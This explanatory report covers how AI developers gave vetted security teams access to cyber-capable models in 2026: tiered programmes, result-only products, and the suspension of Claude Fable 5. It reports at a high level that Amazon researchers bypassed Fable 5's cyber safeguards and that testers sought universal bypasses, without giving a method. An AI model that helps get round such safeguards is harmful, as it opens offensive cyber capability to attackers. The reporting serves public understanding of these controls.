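Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and feared that some developers would be less careful about who could use them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that such models would arrive 6 to 12 months from June. Securing the world's critical software might take years, so Anthropic wanted defenders to start before then. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described this head start as "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before such models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

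The case for giving only a few organisations early access is that so many people use the same software. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every Windows user who installs the update benefits without having access to Mythos. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners in the programme, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each additional member also brings more accounts that someone could steal or misuse. If Anthropic chose well, the first 50 members could therefore provide a large share of the benefit while adding little of the risk.

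OpenAI accepted much of this reasoning, including the urgency, but doubted that withholding a model protects much when attackers can already do a lot with existing ones. The disagreement is partly about how much better Mythos Preview was than those models. While testing it, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. That supports Anthropic's view, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. But Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, even if they missed the most sophisticated ones.

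How long the head start lasted also depended on Anthropic. On 2 June the company wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built the safeguards a general release would need. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5, which gave the public a Mythos-class model that blocked dual-use cyber work. From then on, the members' advantage depended on how well those blocks worked. The members also needed time to fix the flaws they found, and by May Anthropic was describing verification and patching as the bottleneck.

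### Objections to the selection

In April, independent researchers and ordinary corporate security teams had no published way to apply for Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, pointed out that Anthropic had not published its criteria for membership, so outsiders could not judge whether the selection was fair or covered the right organisations.

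The IT services company Techvera objected on behalf of smaller organisations. The United States has about 4,000 federally insured banks and more than 300,000 companies in its defence industry, and almost all of them were outside the programme. Most hospitals were outside it too. Health-ISAC, a body through which healthcare organisations share information about threats, warns in *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber* of fast, coordinated outages that could disrupt patient care across a large region.

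One partial answer to the head-start argument is that a hospital runs mostly bought software, so it gains when the supplier repairs a flaw. A hospital with two security staff might not have had time to use Mythos anyway. But the supplier cannot repair a system that the hospital set up badly, and some hospitals depend on old equipment whose maker no longer issues updates. The answer also applies less well to independent researchers, who often examine products that the manufacturer has neglected. A company that searches its own code also decides what to tell the public about the results.

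Tech Policy Press questioned who has a say, pointing out that Anthropic had turned to very large companies that stood to profit from AI and had brought in no civil society group, labour union or researcher who had spent years studying AI's harms. Most such groups could not have repaired software, so their absence did little to slow the patching, but they could have examined how Anthropic chose its members and whether its claims were accurate. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be best placed to run this work. By October, the US government was the outside party helping to choose members for the most permissive tier.

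### From 50 organisations to about 200

Anthropic accepted part of the criticism on 2 June. It added about 150 organisations, many in industries it said the first group had not represented well, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The new organisations were based in more than 15 countries and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The expansion brought the total to roughly 200 partners (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*).

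Anthropic did not name the new members. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites sources who said they included the security companies Netskope and Rubrik. SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA had also received access. ENISA became an OpenAI partner around the same time.

The expansion still reached very few of those Anthropic thought would need help. In the same announcement, the company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing would have covered one in a thousand of them.

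Anthropic then tried to help defenders who were not members. In August it let business customers run scans with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through its product Claude Security, and set up a $35 million credit fund for open-source security. In October Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that provides engineers, models and research on attackers to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport. This partly answers the objection about small organisations, since a water company without a security team needs people as much as a model.

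### What the partners found, and who counted

Anthropic published two sets of results, one in May and one in October. The largest numbers came from the partners themselves, and outside experts checked only part of the open-source work:

| Finding | Period | Who counted or judged |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in partners' software | April to 22 May | The partners |
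| 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects, 6,202 of them high or critical | Up to 22 May | Mythos Preview's own estimates |
| 1,587 real vulnerabilities among 1,752 of those rated high or critical | Up to 22 May | Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
| At least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities | April to July | Some of the partners, answering a survey |
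| 5,500 further verified vulnerabilities in open-source software | April to October | Anthropic |

The outside review is the best evidence on accuracy. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of the findings they examined as real, but only 62.4% as both real and of high or critical severity. Another 28% were real flaws that the model had rated as more serious than they were. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 were serious vulnerabilities. That estimate assumes the reviewers examined a typical sample. If they started with the most convincing reports, the real figure would be lower.

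Cloudflare, a partner that carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers did. Several other partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

The October total of 129,000 isn't directly comparable with the May count, because it covers flaws of every severity, while the May count includes only those rated high or critical. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), more than 33,000 of the verified vulnerabilities had high or critical ratings by October. The count of serious flaws had therefore roughly tripled since May, while the number of partners had quadrupled.

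Only some partners answered the survey, so Anthropic called its figures a likely undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That would raise the survey's 129,000 to at least 645,000, but this extrapolation deserves less weight than the survey itself. Partners with many findings might have been more willing to answer. Large software companies also have far more code to search than a typical water company, so one group's results are a poor guide to another's.

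The security vendor VulnCheck tried to measure the results from outside. Its report *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026 up to early November. VulnCheck also found that only 217 of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings were marked as fixed. It suspected that the launch had been partly a marketing campaign.

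However, the 442 figure cannot disprove the 129,000 figure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German reply to VulnCheck, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. When Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes a flaw in its own products, the fix does not appear in Anthropic's ledger. A company that fixes a service it runs itself often has no reason to publish a CVE. The largest claim about Glasswing therefore depends on the partners' word, which is a weakness because Anthropic uses the programme's results to justify wider access.

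VulnCheck also noted that attackers had used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and took this as a sign that the rest were of little use to them. But the head start was meant to let defenders fix flaws before attackers could use them. The figure doesn't help decide whether the project worked or the flaws never mattered, because few attacks would follow in either case.

VulnCheck's doubts about accuracy are partly justified. Anthropic reported in November that 94.2% of the findings it had checked were real, which VulnCheck thought hard to reconcile with about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. A duplicate is usually a real flaw that somebody else also found, so it reduces the model's contribution but doesn't make the finding false. The results from curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, are more troubling. Its maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's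 new open-source scanning service, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. VulnCheck observed that the service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Results from one well-inspected project are weak evidence about others, but the high accuracy rates may depend on people checking the reports first.

On 8 October, Anthropic said the partners had found many vulnerabilities, but "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

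### Two programmes become one

Glasswing covered only Anthropic's most restricted model. On the day it launched, Anthropic also promised that security professionals would have a way to get access if its new safeguards on public models blocked their legitimate work. This became the Cyber Verification Program, which had begun by 22 May. The program was free and open to applicants, but it covered only Opus and Sonnet models.

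One member, Cycode, makes security tools for software developers and joined to use Claude for dual-use work. The early programme offered companies like it a single level of access, which could include vulnerability research, penetration testing and red-teaming. In red-teaming, testers imitate a determined attacker to see whether an organisation notices and stops them.

Security teams could therefore get access in two ways. Anthropic chose which organisations could use its strongest model, while anyone could apply to a second programme that offered weaker models. Anthropic said in June that it intended to add Mythos-class models to the second programme, and in August that it would do so within weeks.

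Anthropic merged the two programmes on 6 October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Applicants could now get Mythos 5.1 as well as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but the tasks they could do depended on which of three tiers Anthropic approved them for. The old programme had only one level, but a new applicant who wanted to do penetration testing with the latest Opus model now needed the middle tier.

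Members of the old programmes did not have to apply again. They kept access to the models they were already using, on the old terms, and Anthropic assigned them a tier for the new models.

### Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access

These were the rules at the start of December 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main work permitted** | Running security operations, responding to incidents, analysing malware, writing rules to detect attacks, and sorting and validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red-teaming, imitating known attackers, and building exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques |
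| **Who may apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| **Approved users** | No default limit for organisations; an individual's access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Who reviews applications** | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |

Anthropic offers every tier the same models, which by December included Mythos 5.2. Red Team Access also permits the defensive work allowed in the tier below. Approval at any tier covers work on an organisation's own systems, but work for clients needs separate permission.

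Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, openly malicious requests, mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage and election interference in every tier. These limits apply even when the system's owner has permitted the rest of the tester's work. For instance, a team with Specialized Access may test the systems that run a power grid but may not use Claude to damage the grid's equipment.

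The user limits restrict how far offensive access can spread inside a company. An organisation can give Red Team or Specialized Access only to members of the team named in its application. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator also counts towards the limit, and if the organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within the limit. A bank with 500 security staff might put most of them in Defense Access and reserve a higher tier for its penetration testers.

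Specialized Access is for a narrower group than its description might suggest. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a power station is not enough to qualify a company for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical infrastructure and explain what Red Team Access would not let them do. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into this tier without requiring new approval for current models, though some of them, such as software makers, would not obviously fit the description if they applied today. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, so the move presumably lets them continue work they could already do.

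The new programme addresses much of the April criticism about secrecy, because small companies and independent researchers can now read the conditions and apply. Anthropic still has broad discretion. In October, it said it might refuse an organisation whose main business was not cyber defence, or one in a country where somebody could divert the technology or force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A two-person security firm may now have a better chance than a large contractor that works mostly for an intelligence agency.

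### The lowest tier and its strongest models

Defense Access gives an approved individual a Mythos model with fewer blocks. The same person in OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, gets no reduction in safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. On the choice of model alone, Anthropic now looks more generous to an independent researcher than OpenAI does:

| | Anthropic's Defense Access, early December | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, 30 November |
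|---|---|---|
| **Open to individuals** | Yes | Yes |
| **Newest models with fewer blocks** | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| **Newest models under ordinary safeguards** | None of the models in the programme | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| **Developer's own test of harder work** | 46 of 50 tasks blocked, on Opus 5.5 | 2.0% of advanced requests completed, on GPT-5.6 Sol |

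The last row shows that what a user can do with the same model depends on their access tier. Anthropic tested its tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of cyber tasks. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), a user without approval had every task blocked at the first prompt, and Defense Access blocked 46 of the 50 tasks. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as it did without safeguards. The 16 failures in that tier therefore came from the limits of the model's ability.

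OpenAI's lower tier gave a similar result on different requests. Each company chose its own tests, and OpenAI counted how often the model responded, so nobody can use the figures to rank the two. But they show that each lower tier still blocks most offensive work, even on a model that could do it.

Mythos access has also changed since April. The Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview for penetration testing as well as for finding flaws. Defense Access users get a later Mythos model with work like penetration testing blocked. In October, Anthropic called Opus 5.5 its most capable cyber model yet, and anyone can use it with ordinary safeguards. By then, access to Mythos may therefore have mattered less than permission to do a particular task.

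Some permissions are hard to tell apart. Defense Access lets a user validate a vulnerability, but building an exploit, often the most convincing way to validate one, requires Red Team Access. A researcher who suspects a serious flaw in an open-source library might get help from Mythos with the analysis, then be blocked when asking for an exploit to prove it. In Blue, the researcher would have a less capable model, GPT-6 Sol, and might or might not get further.

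The comparison also depends on how strict each developer's filters were to begin with. OpenAI's "ordinary safeguards" and Anthropic's "fewer blocks" describe changes to different filters, and a strict filter that has been loosened can still block more than an ordinary lenient one. For malware analysis, which both lower tiers permit, Anthropic's offer looks stronger because it comes with the newer models. An outside tester would have to give both tiers the same requests in the same week to find out which blocks less of the work near the line between validating a flaw and exploiting it.

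## Google, and the practice of selling the result instead of the model

Google first offered outsiders a cyber model in July 2026, when it announced that governments and selected partners would get Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only through CodeMender, a tool that searches a customer's code for vulnerabilities and repairs them. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI also began giving customers a strong model's findings or patches without access to the model itself. By November Google was also selling its cyber models directly to customers it had vetted.

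### CodeMender and the first cyber model

Google DeepMind showed CodeMender as an internal project in October 2025, according to The Stack's *Google joins AI vulnerability fight with code fixing agent*. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* describes how the tool works in three stages. It scans the code for likely flaws, builds the program and tries to exploit each flaw to see whether it is real, then writes and tests a patch. The exploit attempts run on the customer's own computer. The model runs on Google's servers and receives only the relevant pieces of code.

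Google changed its plan when it built a specialised model. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud had earlier told customers not to expect a separate cyber version of Gemini, and recommended a strong general model with good tools around it (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*). In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) argued for a small, specialised model. Data can take a huge number of paths through a large program, and a flaw may lie on only one of them. A cheap model can search many more paths for the same money. On the CyberGym test, Google let CodeMender call the model up to five times before producing a single report.

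Google also ran three models a fixed number of times on Chrome's V8 engine. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed issues, compared with 47 for the general Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the 55 were issues that neither of the others found.

Google chose both the test and the rival models. V8 is Google's own software, and Google had trained its models to read large projects like Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. Opus 4.6 was also an easy model to beat by July, since Mozilla's work on Firefox had already suggested that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In a related test on new changes to Chrome's code, Google left out newer rival models because their safeguards made them refuse the task. Those refusals show what customers without vetted access can expect from the models, but not how skilled the models are. One choice worked against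 the small model: Google gave every model the same number of runs, which didn't account for the small model's main advantage, its low price.

Comparing Google's own two models may be more useful. The specialised training produced eight more findings, an increase of 17%. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) pointed out that Google had not published false-positive rates or how many of the patches developers accepted.

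The model was small but could still do harm. Within two hours, a Google team used it to find flaws in public Google services that would let an outsider run code on those services. The model also found a memory flaw in a sensitive service and wrote an exploit for it that worked every time, despite two standard defences.

### The Fairwind Program

On 2 September Google opened the Fairwind Program with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. The program already had more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). That was over three times as many as Anthropic's Project Glasswing had after its June expansion. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others depend on.

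Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google runs background checks on them. Google DeepMind sets these conditions for those it approves:

- Each user must log in individually, with a second proof of identity that a fake login page cannot capture.
- Only internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams may use the cyber models.
- The organisation may not share, redistribute or sell its access.

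Approved teams may run authorised attack simulations, reverse-engineer software and analyse malware, for defence or academic research. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's, Google's published terms don't separate defensive and offensive work into tiers. They describe checks only on organisations, so an independent researcher has no obvious way to apply.

SiliconANGLE reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. In July, Google compared a score from up to five calls with scores its rivals had reported themselves. If it did the same in September, its lead of under three points could come from how the models were tested.

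Google then extended the programme to its largest models. On 1 October it said it would give Fairwind defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails before the public got the ordinary version (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 54.8% on the exploit-writing test ExploitGym, compared with 39.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that Google ran its tests without guardrails, so the score is a better guide to the version Fairwind partners get than to the public one.

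Price may be one of Google's stronger attractions. The ordinary version of Argon launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Google plans to double both prices later. A scan that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would cost $30 at first and $60 after the increase. The same scan would have cost $375 at the April price of Mythos Preview. The saving would be smaller if Argon needed more tokens to find the same flaws, or if Google charged more for the cyber version.

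Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the move to direct sales. From 10 November, approved Fairwind customers could send their own requests to a cyber version of Carbon, without going through CodeMender. A cyber version of Gemini 4 Neon followed on 23 November.

The defenders' head start had also become short. Google announced Carbon for a first group of defenders on 29 October and put the ordinary version on general sale 12 days later. The ordinary version of Neon went on sale five days before the cyber version. Few organisations can find, repair and test much in 12 days, so a Fairwind partner's lasting advantage is permission to do work that the ordinary versions may block.

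### How Anthropic and OpenAI sell results

Anthropic gave the clearest argument for selling results when it widened access to Mythos 5 on 21 August. It considered direct access the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can keep trying to steer the model towards an attack. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert cannot converse with the model to do this. The developer can then serve customers it knows less about, because it restricts the model's output as well as who uses it.

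Anthropic applied the idea in Claude Security, its code-scanning product. From August, any customer on a Claude Enterprise plan could run a scan on Mythos 5 without being a member of Project Glasswing:

1. An administrator turns the product on, and a user selects a repository, the stored code of a project.
2. Mythos 5 scans the code for vulnerabilities.
3. The user receives a list of findings. Each has a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix.
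4. To make the repair, the user opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on whichever models the organisation already has. The scan gives no wider access to Mythos.
5. A person reviews and approves each patch.

Anthropic was also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products. A product that fixes vulnerabilities might run the model in the background and show the user only a list of patches. The user could not ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic and its partners would also check that the model stayed within the product's task.

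OpenAI relied more on human experts. On 10 August it expanded its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners. Seven are technology companies, such as Cisco and Cloudflare, and nine are service firms, including Accenture, KPMG and the security testers NCC Group. Partners can get either of OpenAI's access tiers, so a client can hire a partner's staff to run a penetration test with a Daybreak Red model and doesn't have to apply for Red access. The partner agrees on the limits of the job with the client and reviews the findings.

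Customers have different amounts of control under these arrangements:

| Route | What the customer receives | Who directs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Security | Findings and suggested patches | Anthropic's product, on code the customer selects |
| Security products with Mythos 5 inside | One kind of output, such as a patch or an alert | The security company's product |
| OpenAI's partner programme | A service, such as a penetration test, or a product | The partner |
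| CodeMender | Findings, exploit checks and patches | Google's agent, with guidance from the customer |
| Fairwind cyber models, used directly | The model's own answers | The customer |

### How much protection a restricted output gives

Restricting outputs protects well against a customer who wants a finished exploit, as long as the product never supplies one. It does less to stop a customer who only wants to know where the flaws are. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code the customer owns, but a criminal can put a copy of an open-source library in a repository as easily as its maintainer can. The findings would then describe flaws in every product that uses the library. Even a patch on its own shows where the flaw was, through the lines it changes. The criminal would still have to write the exploit without help from Mythos, and Anthropic offers scans only to business customers with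 an Enterprise plan, which probably deters some criminals too.

CodeMender is less restrictive than Claude Security. At every stage, customers can add their own instructions about the software and its likely attackers, and the verification stage depends on trying exploits. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CodeMender builds and runs these exploits in isolated environments that the customer manages. A determined customer could therefore probably recover a working exploit from one of these environments.

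Google deals with part of this risk inside the tool. If the ordinary version of Argon or Carbon blocks a request to write an exploit or verify a flaw, CodeMender retries it with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, or with the ordinary 3.8 Flash if the customer has no Fairwind access. An unvetted customer may therefore still get help with verification, but from a weaker model.

Partner programmes move some of the risk to the partners. If each of OpenAI's 16 named partners served 1,000 clients (an invented number), OpenAI could reach 16,000 organisations by checking 16. The partners know their clients, so they may well notice a suspicious job sooner than OpenAI would. But someone who stole a partner's account would get access to the model itself, and could hide their activity among the records of 1,000 legitimate clients. OpenAI says the safeguards on partners' work "can include" identity checks, logging,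 monitoring and human oversight, depending on the job, so it is unclear how many apply to any one client.

Selling results can also let a developer ask customers to give up less privacy. CodeMender keeps session data for at most seven days, customers can delete it sooner, and Google Cloud says that no Google engineer can read it. Anthropic's vetted users normally have to accept that staff may review flagged work. A testing firm with confidential client records might therefore prefer CodeMender's terms. But Google has separate abuse-monitoring terms for customers who buy direct use of its cyber models.

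### Researchers, and dependence on the developer

A fixed product suits a company that wants its own code repaired, but it suits researchers poorly because they often need to follow a suspicion by asking the model a question, testing the answer and asking another. Claude Security scans source code, so it can't help someone studying malware or a router whose maker keeps the code secret. People who receive only results may also find them hard to check. The curl maintainers, for example, had to judge findings from a scan they had not directed.

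Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, runs a free programme that scans critical public infrastructure. Google said that Argon, through this programme, had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. It said the flaw exposed sensitive personal information and that earlier models had missed it. Hospitals can benefit from this work without providing staff or money, or applying for access. But they depend on someone else to fix the flaw, and Zorz noted that Google did not say whether anyone had.

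Security vendors that build on these models depend on companies that also compete with them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sell a code-scanning product, and each decides which models its partners can use and on what terms. Developers also retire models quickly. Google was still using Gemini 3.6 Flash as a comparison in July, but it scheduled the model's retirement for 19 November. CodeMender requests to the model fail after that date. Vendors have to retest their products after each retirement, and their customers may not know that the underlying model has changed.

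If one of a vendor's customers misuses a model, the developer may block the vendor's whole account, which cuts off every other customer. On 11 November, Google made a partial remedy generally available to companies that resell its ordinary Gemini models. These companies can tag each request with an anonymous label for the end user, so that Google Cloud can act against that user alone.

A large vendor can protect itself by joining several programmes, as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks did by joining both Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Customers of a developer's own product have less choice. Google called CodeMender "model-agnostic" in July, but it ran only on Gemini models at the time, and in mid-November its instructions for choosing a model still listed only Gemini.

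### Other developers

Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral do not appear to have published a comparable programme for their own models by early December 2026, though any of them may have private arrangements with security companies. Meta's Muse models went on sale through Google Cloud on 9 November as an ordinary preview, with no cyber version for vetted users. Microsoft and Amazon take part mainly through other developers' models. Both are Glasswing partners, and Amazon also sells access to OpenAI's tiers. Mistral releases many of its models as open weights, so it could not enforce vetting for those. A security team blocked by one of xAI's models has no known procedure for getting the block lifted.

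## The suspension of Claude Fable 5: a rival's report, a government order and a stricter filter

AI developers decided for themselves how much security work their public models would do until June 2026, when the US government overruled Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign user, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter that also interrupted ordinary programming more often.

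### 9 June: the launch filters and the complaints

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on the same day that it gave Project Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, classifiers redirected cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, and users were told when this happened. Anthropic also required all Fable 5 traffic to be retained for 30 days, partly to study attempts to get past the filters.

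The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks when testers did not try to evade them. Over 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no universal bypass, meaning one that opens up a wide range of harmful work, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not prevent such bypasses completely. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it would notice them before anyone used them at scale.

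Security workers immediately complained that the filters caught too much. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US found that terms central to defensive work, such as "CVE", often caused requests to be sent there too. The filters became a joke among security researchers on launch day, according to an open letter described in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

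Some of these blocks were mistakes, but Anthropic intended others. In July, it published a list of what the classifiers were meant to stop, which described incident response as a harmless use they should allow. Looking for vulnerabilities that other models can already find fell into a separate category, "low-risk dual use". Anthropic blocked a large fraction of those requests as a safety margin, so even when the filter worked as intended, it could turn away a researcher who wanted a routine code review.

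Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is compatible with all of this because it is an average across all users. If security workers accounted for 2% of sessions (a hypothetical number) and the filter interrupted all of those sessions, they would add only two percentage points to the average.

### 11 and 12 June: from a phone call to a shutdown

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon had already told Anthropic. Jassy raised the matter during a call with the White House about something else, and White House officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration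 that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

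The order was an export control, which requires a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. US rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic therefore needed a licence for any foreign user anywhere, including its foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

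The order used the law in a new way. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the software itself, was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote use, which suggests that it did not already have it. The law firm also thought there was a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but using that worry to justify a worldwide licence requirement had no precedent. One Fable 5 customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

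### Amazon's several interests

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It sold Claude models through its cloud business and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. It also competes with Anthropic by developing its own AI models.

Amazon's interests conflicted. The shutdown removed a product from its cloud and threatened the value of its stake in Anthropic while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. But it also took a rival to Amazon's own models off the market. A large cloud provider also has an ordinary reason to report a weakness that might help someone attack its customers.

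No public evidence shows which of these considerations, if any, motivated Jassy. He told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because the White House asked. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

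The procedure is easier to judge than the motive. There was no agreed standard for how serious a bypass had to be before a developer should withdraw a model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reports. This process offers little protection against a competitor's exaggerated report, even if Amazon's report was sincere.

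### What the government said

In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials gave other reasons, mostly anonymously, and told Axios that rival models had not reached the level of Mythos and so did not pose the same national security threat.

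They also objected to how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the bypass as minor and refused to fix it. A source close to the company denied any refusal. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the most serious allegation, that the bypass opened up the full cyber abilities of the stronger model, Mythos 5, which would have removed the main difference between it and Fable 5. Anthropic rejected the allegation, and the outside experts who publicly described Amazon's findings saw no sign of such access.

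The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber filter to bypass and was available only to chosen partners. Other worries probably contributed to the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China.

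A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials never mentioned Chinese access to Mythos in their talks about Fable 5. If Chinese access was the real concern, a better filter on the public model would not address it.

### Anthropic's defence

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to bypasses, and that if one narrow bypass were enough to force a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models. This part of the defence is strong, because many AI security experts agree that people can get around every current model's safeguards to some degree, and Anthropic had warned of this at launch.

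Anthropic also said that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It shared Amazon's findings with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She concluded that Fable 5 had done work that defenders need every day, and that no fix could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence (Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*). Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Andrew Morris of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence also thought the findings were far from dangerous.

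Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris believed she was then the only outside expert to have read the full findings, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders wanted than of how serious the bypass was.

The last part of the defence was that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Anthropic later published a comparison showing that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

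### How far the comparison with other models goes

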